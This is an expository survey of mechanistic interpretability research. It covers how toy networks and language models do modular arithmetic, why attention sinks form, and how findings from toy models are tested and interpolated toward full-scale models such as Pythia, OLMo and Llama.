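Zhong and colleagues next trained many transformers that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks mostly learned the Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was below a certain threshold, and mostly learned the Clock when it was above. The threshold was higher in wider networks. The researchers explain that extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention, which still assigns just one number to each token. Some networks seemed to run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

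Many other networks used neither algorithm in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test of how circular their embeddings were, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. These percentages come from networks with artificially weakened attention, so they don't measure how common each solution is in standard transformers. But the results do show that the commonly cited algorithm is one of several that solve the task.

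How much the difference between the Clock and the Pizza matters depends on the level of description. Both put numbers on circles and favour the answer whose angle matches that of a + b, so a claim about circles could hold for both networks even if a claim about multiplication held for only one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the varied circuits found so far.

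*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the circular account to an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. It found that the generator combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities. This analysis covers the simplest case, in which each number always has the same picture.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies multiplication modulo a prime, which had looked much messier than addition because the networks appeared to use every frequency. The paper argues that researchers had looked for frequencies with the numbers in the wrong order. Multiplication becomes addition when each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base, because the exponents add. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. After reordering the numbers by their exponents,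 the paper found only a few frequencies and an algorithm much like the one for addition. When an analysis finds no simple structure in a toy model, the researcher may only have chosen the wrong coordinates.

### One network, several explanations

The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms in different networks, but researchers have also given conflicting explanations of the same kind of network. That network's task was to take two permutations of five objects and name the permutation that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so the full table of pairs has 14,400 entries. This task and modular addition are both examples of group composition.

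Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network generalises the rotation method by representing each permutation as a matrix, multiplying the two matrices and picking the candidate whose matrix matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up exactly but came to a different conclusion, finding that nearly every neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value was shared by a set of permutations (a coset), such as all those that move object 1 to the same position.

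A neuron that checks whether object 1 ends up in position 5 illustrates their account. The first permutation moves object 1 to some position, and the second moves the object at some position to position 5. If those two positions are the same, object 1 ends up in position 5. The network assigns the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first permutation and the negatives of these for the second, so the two values sum to zero exactly when the positions match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of object and final position, identify the permutation without any matrix multiplication.

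Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should preserve it, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. On their account this should help, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every mismatch that gives a negative sum. The change cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account did not predict this improvement, and that most of the evidence for that account fitted their own equally well. They could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of multiplying by 1 or −1.

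Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors. Multiplying these vectors by any of the matrices identified by Chughtai's team reorders them. The main example has five evenly spaced vectors. Many permutations move a given vector to the same place, which explains why neurons take the same value across a coset.

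Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to build an idealised version of the trained network, then calculating how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network is greater than the maximum difference, the real network must also be correct. An explanation that captures the important structure should therefore let us prove high accuracy in less time than trying every input.

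Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the proposed structure. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, but they point out that this doesn't refute it, because a partly correct explanation can fail this test if it leaves too much unspecified.

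They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it less than they had seemed to. This dispute was about a network with a single hidden layer, trained on a task for which the researchers could test every input.

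### A number helix in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked for the Clock in three language models. When asked to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Inside GPT-J, the vectors for numbers had periodic components, as in the toy model, and also a component that grew steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled these vectors as a helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. These periods match the decimal system, whereas in the toy model the numbers were arbitrary symbols and the frequencies differed from run to run. For 67 + 58, the circle with period 10 can supply the last digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 narrows the answer to 25 or 125. Something else, such as the linear component,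 is needed to distinguish between those two.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers took the state for the first number in a source prompt and patched it into a prompt with a different first number. At the most effective layer, patching the complete state raised the score of the source prompt's answer by 8.34, and patching only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. A general-purpose summary of the state, built from its main directions of variation, raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

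On some other tasks (integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation), the helix restored less of the answer than the general-purpose summary did. The vectors probably contain structure that those tasks use and the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. With these neurons' inputs replaced by fitted waves, the model kept about three-quarters of that performance.

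GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture too. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10. Answers that differ by 10 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they should be easy to confuse. Failing to carry a digit could also produce such errors, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the sum required carrying.

Llama 3.1 8B fits the Clock algorithm less well, although it is the most accurate of the three models. It represents the input numbers as helices, but patching in a helix for a + b restored less of its answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it probably uses a modified or additional algorithm. They suggest that its gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed copies of their input, may be responsible, but they did not test this. Gated MLPs could instead make the Clock easier to implement,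 since it requires multiplication.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" acknowledges that it does not identify how any of the models gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. The researchers suspect that the models use trigonometric identities but could not isolate the computation. This step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, which also starts with circles for a and b and ends with an angle for a + b. The evidence therefore supports the claim that GPT-J adds using circular representations, but does not establish that its method is the Clock.

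### Heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the arithmetic of language models as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, individual neurons respond to patterns in a problem and promote the answers that fit, and many neurons together produce the right answer. They classify neurons by the results they promote, such as numbers in a certain range or with certain digits. For example, one neuron in layer 30 mostly promotes 5, 05 and 005.

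The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever a + b ends in 5 follows a simple heuristic, but its response also depends on a position on the circle with period 10. Looking at single neurons often can't settle which account is right, because the accounts differ over whether the neurons depend on a shared representation of the sum. For GPT-J, the patching results suggest that they do, because a helix for a + b with only nine components could replace much of the state at the last position. The evidence is weaker for Llama. Nikankin's team found neurons in a closely related Llama model with activity patterns unlike those in GPT-J, which is one reason Kantamneni and Tegmark expect Llama to use a different algorithm.

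A model may also use both methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that compact circuits and shallow heuristics coexist in language models. Training only on modular addition with strong weight decay tends to leave a toy network with one compact solution. A language model has much more capacity and far more varied training data, so finding the toy model's algorithm there does not rule out others working alongside it.

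### A replacement that gives the right output for the wrong reason

Researchers sometimes simplify a language model by replacing some of its parts instead of training a small network from scratch. A transcoder, for example, is a second network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. A mechanism found in the transcoder explains the MLP only to the extent that both compute the output in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a small example in which the two computations differ.

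The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU neurons per number. When trained on random lists, the transcoder learned these same neurons. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature that activated on this list and produced the whole answer, although the original layer doesn't treat this list specially. Training rewarded the transcoder for keeping few features active, and memorising the answer takes one active feature instead of three.

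The original layer and its replacement give the same outputs on the repeated list, but their outputs can differ when an input changes slightly. For example, a memorised feature might multiply (1, 1, 1) by ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). It correctly gives (1, 1, 1) for the input (1, 1, 1), but if the first number falls to 0.9, it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1). The feature makes every output depend on all three inputs, whereas each output of the original layer depends only on its own input.

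To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match these sensitivities (the layer's Jacobian) as well as the outputs. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects that an exact match would be the wrong goal in a real model, where superposition blurs the sensitivities. Still, the example shows that a close match on the training data, even layer by layer, does not guarantee the same mechanism.

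### Checks to run

Nanda and colleagues examined four more networks with the same architecture, trained from different seeds. All used the Fourier algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed between networks. A description that named frequency 14 would have been true of only one network. With more seeds, the researcher can also report how many networks an explanation covers, and Wu and colleagues' figure of about half is more informative than a detailed account of one clean run.

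The researcher should make small changes to the architecture, varying width, depth and the strength of attention, and check the algorithm as well as the accuracy each time. If a modest change replaces the Clock with the Pizza, then a language model, which differs from the toy in many more ways, could easily have either. The researcher should then predict that the language model shares only what stayed the same across the changes, such as the circles.

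**Inputs outside the training range.** *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers to recognise properly nested brackets. The networks could also classify the training data by checking whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but they differed on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not nested. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, others rejected most of them, and a third group went by the first bracket. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either that rule or the counting rule, depending partly on the seed.

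The modular addition table contains every number, so a researcher can't test the model on unfamiliar ones. But they can insert vectors that don't correspond to any number, such as a point between 3 and 4 on the circle, and compare the model's output with what the algorithm would produce.

Halving the length of one input vector could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, whereas removing the circles would damage both. In the ideal Clock, the scores are products of the two vectors, so all of them halve and the answer stays the same. In the ideal Pizza, the average moves towards the longer vector, which can change the answer. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, with k = 1 and the vector for 3 halved, the Clock still gives 2 but the Pizza gives 4. A trained network will follow neither ideal exactly, so the researcher should first try the intervention on networks already known to use each algorithm. As Wu and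 colleagues' experience with the coset interventions illustrates, a test supports an explanation only if networks that work differently would fail it.

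## Testing a toy model's predictions in a language model: attention sinks

Once researchers know how a toy network works, they can use it to predict what they should find in a language model. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) started with a puzzle about attention sinks in language models, reproduced it in a toy model, and tested the toy's predictions in two models with 7 billion parameters. Other groups have since tried related design changes in models with up to 15 billion parameters.

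### Three observations in language models

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of a head's attention while contributing little. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token received the most attention up to 98% of the time in popular models such as Llama. In many models this token only marks the start of the text, so it carries no information about the content.

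Guo and colleagues describe two other effects that accompany attention sinks. In heads with a sink, the sink token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The residual stream vector is also much longer at the sink token than at other tokens through nearly all layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink and both of these effects appear even on a text as simple as "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The few huge activations also make it hard to store the model's numbers with fewer bits.

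Earlier researchers suggested that heads put unneeded attention on the sink. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the sink token's value vector shrinks and its residual stream grows.

### A task that needs attention only sometimes

Guo and colleagues designed the Bigram-Backcopy task, which generates sequences from 64 characters after a start token. The program usually draws the next character at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from a small Shakespeare dataset. But after one of the three most common characters ("t", "e" and the space), called triggers, it copies the character before the trigger, so "he" is always followed by "h".

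The random transitions depend only on the current character, so an MLP can learn them without attention. Copying requires the previous character, which only attention can supply, so one head is useful only at triggers. The start token is visible from every position and carries no information, so the head can attend to it harmlessly when there is nothing to copy. When Guo and colleagues left out the start token, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead.

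Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP until its predictions were nearly optimal. At triggers, the head attended to the previous character. At most other positions, it attended to the start token, which had the shortest value vector. They call the head "active" at triggers and "dormant" elsewhere. Ablating the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but didn't affect the other predictions. Ablating the MLP ruined the model's predictions of ordinary transitions, but copying stayed much better than chance.

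### How the sink and the small value vector reinforce each other

A softmax head can't attend to nothing, because its weights must add up to one. At a non-trigger position, anything it copies from earlier characters disturbs the MLP's prediction. Suppose the start token has an attention score of α and the M other characters all score zero. The start token's share of the attention is then

e^α / (e^α + M).

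With 100 other characters, the start token gets about 1% of the attention when α is 0, 50% when α is 4.6, and 99% when α is 9.2. A high score on the start token can therefore switch the head off.

This works only if the start token's value vector is harmless. If the vector is small, moving attention to the start token reduces the disturbance, so training raises α. Once the start token has most of the attention, any part of its value vector that favours particular characters distorts almost every non-trigger prediction, so training removes that part. Attending to the start token then does even less harm. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

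They worked out how fast it happens in a simplified network whose MLP already predicts the transitions perfectly. When α is large, the disturbance is proportional to e^(−α), and the extra loss to its square. The pressure to raise α therefore weakens quickly:

dα/dt ∝ e^(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ log t,

apart from a term that stays bounded. Training for 100 times as long adds only about 2.3 to the score. If α is instead held fixed at a large value, the start token's value vector shrinks to roughly 1/√64, or one-eighth, of its random initial length.

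The derivation analyzes each half of the process with the other half held fixed. The combined equations also allow a stable state without a sink, in which the start token's value vector exactly cancels whatever the head copies from the other characters. This cancellation is possible because the simplified theory assumes that every sequence has the same character counts. A fixed vector cannot cancel content that varies, which may be why the trained networks developed large sinks anyway.

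*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) supports this reading with a proof about a similar task, where the model must average the preceding random content at a trigger and output zero elsewhere. A single softmax layer can make its error vanishingly small only if it puts nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the task without a sink.

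Guo and colleagues did not find the long residual vectors in one-layer or two-layer networks. The smallest network that produced them had two full layers followed by an extra MLP. In three-layer networks, the length of the residual vector at the start token grew in proportion to training time. The researchers tentatively attribute this growth to Adam, the usual optimiser, which divides each update by the size of recent gradients. As the gradient shrinks, Adam can keep the steps about the same size, so the vector keeps growing.

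### The tests in Llama 2 and OLMo

If sinks mark dormant heads, some heads in a language model should have a sink on one kind of text and not on another. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 2 7B. Head 25 in layer 16 attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text but spreads its attention over the content of code from GitHub. Ablating this head made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

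However, the researchers chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret. They also show two other heads. One is more active on Wikipedia than on code, and the other switches on and off with no visible difference between the two sources. The example shows that such heads exist, but not what share of a model's sinks they account for.

To test the account of training, they used checkpoints of OLMo 7B and measured its layer 24. They compared four quantitative predictions from the toy with what they found:

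| Prediction | Simplified theory | Toy transformers | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink's advantage in attention score grows with the logarithm of training time | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| The sink's value vector keeps getting shorter | yes | yes | consistent |
| The sink's residual vector lengthens in proportion to training time | inconclusive | yes | consistent |
| Different tokens give the sink nearly the same attention score | yes | yes | consistent |

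The sink's score advantage did rise roughly logarithmically between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but the researchers examined only four checkpoints in that range, counting both ends. Many curves that rise and flatten would fit four points. Examining more checkpoints in that range would make this a much better test.

The value vectors of all tokens shrank early in training, so shrinkage alone does little to distinguish the sinks. But the sinks' value vectors became much shorter than the rest while the score advantage was rising, as mutual reinforcement predicts. The residual vector at the first token lengthened steadily, while those at other tokens did not.

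The fourth prediction is the most impressive because, according to Guo and colleagues, nobody had documented the effect before, and they might not have measured it without the toy model. The theory predicts that in the final stage all non-trigger tokens give the sink the same score. To test this, they appended each of 128 random tokens to the sentences about summer and winter and recorded the attention scores from that last token. Across the 128 tokens, the scores for the first token and for the period, which was also a sink, varied far less than the scores for the other words.

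All four predictions concern the shape of a curve or the spread of some scores, not a specific number, so other theories could make them too. The predictions were tested in only one layer of one model, although the main patterns also held on 128 short Wikipedia extracts. The checkpoints show only that the sink and the short value vector developed together, not that each caused the other.

### Changing the design

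Retraining a model with a different design gives stronger evidence about causes. In the toy model, replacing softmax with ReLU attention removed all three effects. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale its updates, removed the long residual vectors but left the attention sinks.

The first remedy has worked well in language models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) prevented sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters by using sigmoid attention, whose weights, like those of ReLU attention, need not add up to one. *Softpick* (2025) has the closest test of ReLU itself. It found that 48% of heads gave the first token more than a fifth of their attention on average with ordinary softmax, compared with 8% with a variant called "ReLU softmax".

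Kaul and colleagues made a smaller change, adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that a head can give low weights to every token. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the first token received the most attention 53% of the time without this change and 2% with it. *Softpick* reports that the same change only reduced the share of heads with sinks from 48% to 24%, but the paper measures sinks differently.

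Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, and added a gate, which the toy study did not include. The gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's state. If sinks exist to switch heads off, they should disappear when a gate can do this directly. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the gate.

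Two other gates were less effective. One that did not depend on the input left the first token with 36.4% of the attention. Another, which acted on the value vectors and so depended on the tokens being read instead of the current token, left it with 29.7%. To remove the sink, a gate must therefore be able to switch a head off for a particular current token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Input-dependent gates for each head reduced the paper's measure of sinks from 46.0% to 6.4%, while fixed gates reduced it only to 41.3%.

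This is good evidence that sinks substitute for an off switch. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the gating evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that newer models differ in context length and architecture.

Evidence for the SGD remedy is much more limited, partly because SGD trains transformers slowly. For that reason, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared the two optimisers in a small image classifier, where SGD produced fewer extreme activations. Kaul and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with SGD for eight times as long as their other models. The largest activations fell from 432 to between 13 and 18, depending on the version of SGD. But this model already had the modified softmax and almost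 no sinks, so the experiment couldn't show whether SGD leaves sinks in place.

OrthoAdam, the paper's own optimiser, makes Adam's adjustments in rotated coordinates and is in some ways a closer test. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, the first token still received the most attention 42% of the time, compared with 53% under Adam. Its largest activations fell only from 7,018 to 4,285. The sinks persisted, as the toy model would suggest, but so did most of the extreme activation at the sink. OrthoAdam is not SGD, so this result doesn't settle whether the toy model's prediction is right.

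Later work confirms that sinks can exist without long residual vectors. Sun and colleagues trained a model in which a function that acts on each number separately replaced the usual normalisation. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of sinks rose from 46% to 61%. This is compatible with the toy model's ablation, where removing the first layer's output eliminated both the long residual vector and the sink in the next layer. The ablation shows that the trained toy model had come to rely on that output, but a network retrained under different conditions can learn to form sinks another way.

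### Rival explanations

Sun and colleagues agree that sinks act as a kind of gate, but they think the main purpose is to help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. The first token receives attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. When they trained models only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, their measure of sinks fell from 46% to 13%. It fell to 1.2% when they used only positions 2,048 to 4,096.

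The toy could not have predicted this result, because all its sequences were 256 characters long. Its explanation also doesn't easily account for the result, since a head can have nothing useful to add late in a text as well as early. Perhaps an average over thousands of tokens varies little from text to text, so a head can spread its attention widely without causing much disturbance. Training the toy on longer sequences, and leaving the early positions out of the loss, would test this with little compute.

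Another explanation is that sinks control how much information from different tokens gets mixed. Ran-Milo describes a head in Gemma 7B that other researchers have used to support this view. The head responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. This behavior fits the active-dormant account equally well, so finding more heads like it won't show which explanation is better.

There may also be several kinds of sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces a circuit that produces sinks in GPT-2, but notes that each component of the circuit is missing from some other model that still has sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found a weaker kind of sink that arises mainly in the middle layers and may last for only some of the later layers. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026)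 says that researchers have lacked a practical way to distinguish the computations behind sinks that look alike.

The toy also doesn't fully explain why the first token is usually the sink. OLMo has no start token, yet its first token becomes a sink even when the words of the sentence are shuffled. The toy behaves differently when it has no start token. Guo and colleagues point to the mask on later tokens, which leaves only the first token visible from every position. Kaul and colleagues tested this by removing the mask among the first ten tokens in a GPT-2 model. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. The mask evidently influences where the sink forms, but it can't explain why the sink formed on the fifth token rather than one of the other nine.

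### An order for the tests

A researcher with a different toy model can test it in much the same order, starting with the tests that take the least work and deciding in advance what results would count as failure.

1. **Presence.** Look for the toy's pattern in the language model on many texts, and count how many components show it. If the pattern is absent, there is little reason to pay for the later tests.

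2. **Causal role.** Ablate the component both where the toy predicts that it matters and where it predicts that it doesn't. A head that matters equally on code and on Wikipedia would not be dormant on either, whatever its attention pattern looked like. Choose heads by a fixed rule, and include some that don't show the pattern.

3. **Course of training.** Use checkpoints to see whether the parts of the mechanism develop in the predicted order. This test can refute a causal story more easily than it can confirm one.

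4. **Quantity.** Derive a number, a curve or a relationship that rival explanations would not also predict, preferably one that nobody has measured yet. Work out how many checkpoints or examples it would take to tell the alternatives apart.

5. **Effect of a change in design.** Retrain the model with a change that should remove the mechanism, and with a similar change that should not, as Qiu and colleagues did with their different gates. This is the most expensive test, so try it first in the smallest language model that passes the others, then repeat it at larger sizes.

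## Finding where the toy model and the language model part ways

Some of a toy model's predictions fail in a language model, and others are impractical to test there. The attention-sink research ran into both problems. Training only on late positions nearly removed the sinks, which the toy model did not predict, and nobody has cleanly tested the toy model's prediction about SGD at scale. In either case, researchers can build systems between the toy model and the language model to find out how far the mechanism survives.

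### Changing one property at a time

Ziming Liu proposes connecting the toy model to the real model by a path of small changes, an approach Liu calls interpolation. It is meant to answer critics of toy models, who often object that an effect found in a toy may be absent from a real model or have entirely different causes there. If the researcher fully understands the toy and the real model behaves differently, the behavior must change somewhere along the path, abruptly or gradually, and the place where it changes points to what the toy was missing. Liu recommends moving steadily from simple to complex (or the reverse) and changing one feature per step.

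A researcher can vary the network and the data separately, so there is more than one way to get from the toy model to the full one. The student with the misbehaving image generator had simplified both at once, and the measurement used in the toy did not carry over to the real generator. Liu suggested training the large network on one photograph per class instead, which would help locate the cause. The variety of real photographs could not be the cause if the odd behaviour persisted. If it disappeared, the student could add photographs until it returned. Liu does not report how the experiment turned out.

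Researchers can also start with the real data and simplify it. In another of Liu's projects, a student invented a simple dataset, but a large model behaved differently on it than on real data. Making the invented data more complex did not help. The team then noticed that the real data had an adjustable setting that could make it simpler.

If ten changes separate the toy model from the language model, a researcher can find the one that alters the mechanism in about four tests instead of ten by testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the gap, provided the mechanism changes only once along the way. The changes can also interact. Adding MLPs might make a large difference to a six-layer network but none to a two-layer one, so a finding about MLPs holds only for the depth tested.

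In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) studied why language models develop induction heads, function vectors and self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. They varied the data while keeping the network fixed. In their smallest experiment, every sequence consisted of several segments. In one version of the data, a hidden topic chosen once per sequence influenced all the segments. The other version had no topic but kept the segments and the surface statistics. Induction heads, function vectors and self-repair between heads developed strongly with the topic and stayed near zero without it.

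They then trained larger identical models on two kinds of artificial text and compared them with OLMo-1B, which was trained on real text. In the first kind, called flat text here, each word depended only on the few words before it. In the second, a grammar built documents out of sections, sentences and phrases. The model trained on flat text developed none of the three effects. The model trained on the grammar formed induction heads at around 6,000 steps, on a curve much like OLMo's.

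The two kinds of text differ in vocabulary as well as hierarchy, although Rohweder and colleagues regard hierarchy as the only difference. The grammar gives each document its own set of common words, so the beginning of a document helps to predict the rest. In the flat text, word probabilities are the same everywhere. Training a third model on flat text with document-specific vocabulary would separate the two causes. The smaller experiment is cleaner evidence because it removed only the topic.

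### Growing, shrinking or turning into something else

*What's the difference* (Liu, 2026) sorts small-model phenomena by what happens to them as models grow. They can expand (become more pronounced), shrink (become harder to see) or transform (turn into a different phenomenon). People who think only large models are worth studying expect shrinkage. Liu is betting on expansion and transformation, but would agree more strongly with those people if every phenomenon turned out to shrink.

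All three outcomes occur in the Pythia models. In Trott's seed study, previous-token attention grew stronger with model size. Ablating the heads that settle a word's meaning did about thirty times less damage in the 410-million-parameter model than in the 14-million-parameter model. As models grow, few-shot accuracy comes to depend much more on function vector heads than on induction heads.

Whether the toy model and the language model appear to differ can depend on the measurement. If the larger model spreads the same job over more heads, ablating one head has a smaller effect, even though the mechanism as a whole is just as important. The researcher should therefore also count the heads involved and ablate them all together.

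A claim of transformation needs the most evidence, because a researcher could use it to explain away any failed prediction. To show that mechanism A has turned into B, a researcher would want intermediate model sizes or checkpoints in which the same component partly performs both. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers a hint of such a change. In Pythia-160M, some induction heads stopped acting as induction heads and other components seemed to take over. This did not happen in the 14-million-parameter model, and the paper leaves the explanation open.

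### Systems between the toy and the full-scale model

Toy language models are the closest step from a synthetic task, followed by somewhat larger networks trained on restricted text, usually Eldan and Li's TinyStories (2023). TinyStories contains 2 million short synthetic stories written with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) notes that models with fewer than 50 million parameters do well on it. The stories keep grammar and simple reasoning but leave out most factual knowledge. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) therefore expects simple circuits to form, such as the one for indirect objects, but not very intricate ones.

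*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain the exact words "Once upon a time" and that none has labels. Labels would let a researcher change one property of the stories, such as their theme, and keep the rest. The paper offers a more varied replacement and a set of trained models.

There are also families of language models with public checkpoints. Pythia runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the main experiments because all sizes share the same tokenizer and training data order, and each has 154 checkpoints, including ten between steps 1 and 512. Other families have gaps in their checkpoints during the period when many mechanisms form. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are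 about 94 billion tokens apart. Induction heads usually form within the first 5 billion tokens, so neither family's checkpoints capture their formation.

Some families allow other comparisons. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares sizes using OLMo-2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also compares training mixes using two models with 7 billion parameters each: Amber, trained mostly on ordinary language, and Crystal, trained on a mix with much more code.

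A checkpoint from a longer run is not a substitute for a model trained on less data. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints from a run of 160 billion tokens with models that completed full runs of 20 or 40 billion. The checkpoints did consistently worse than the complete runs on the same number of tokens. Unlike the checkpoints, the complete runs had taken the learning rate through its whole schedule.

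Comparisons between families usually change many properties at once. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose attention heads share keys and values in groups. Disabling 80% of the induction behaviour took two to six ablations in the Qwen models, but 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the shared keys and values, while acknowledging that the families also differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. The counts are also hard to compare because ablating a shared component disrupts every head that uses it. Training matched models with and without sharing would isolate its effect.

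*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that, even within a family, larger models also differ from smaller ones in how their components connect, how well they perform and how many redundant pathways they have, and that five models are too few to separate these effects. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have circuit graphs of about the same size, with roughly 11,000 and 10,000 possible connections, and their circuits behaved similarly. Pooling data from different models can also suggest a relationship that doesn't hold within them. In one case, two measurements had a correlation of 0.96 across all the models, but the correlation within individual models averaged only 0.01.

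Results from a smaller model can still show where to look in a larger one. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned a mapping from the important components of one model to those of another. They tested it on tasks left out of the mapping's training. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average for preserving behaviour, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random ones. The predictions got worse over larger gaps in size and were much weaker for Qwen2.5. The mapping can help find components, but it doesn't establish that the two models use them in the same way.

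### Circuits across training and size in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues made the most complete comparison within one of these families. They used four tasks that small models can learn: identifying the indirect object, choosing a later year, matching a pronoun to a name's usual gender, and making a verb agree with its subject. Across 300 billion tokens of training, they measured behaviour in models with up to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion.

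Models of different sizes generally learned a task after seeing similar amounts of text. Beyond a certain size, more parameters did not speed up learning. On the indirect-object task, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million, and more slowly than the models in between.

The components were much less stable than the behaviour. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main "successor" head, which makes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week more likely, lost that role late in training as a head in another layer took it over. Performance did not fall in either case. Circuits in larger models generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next.

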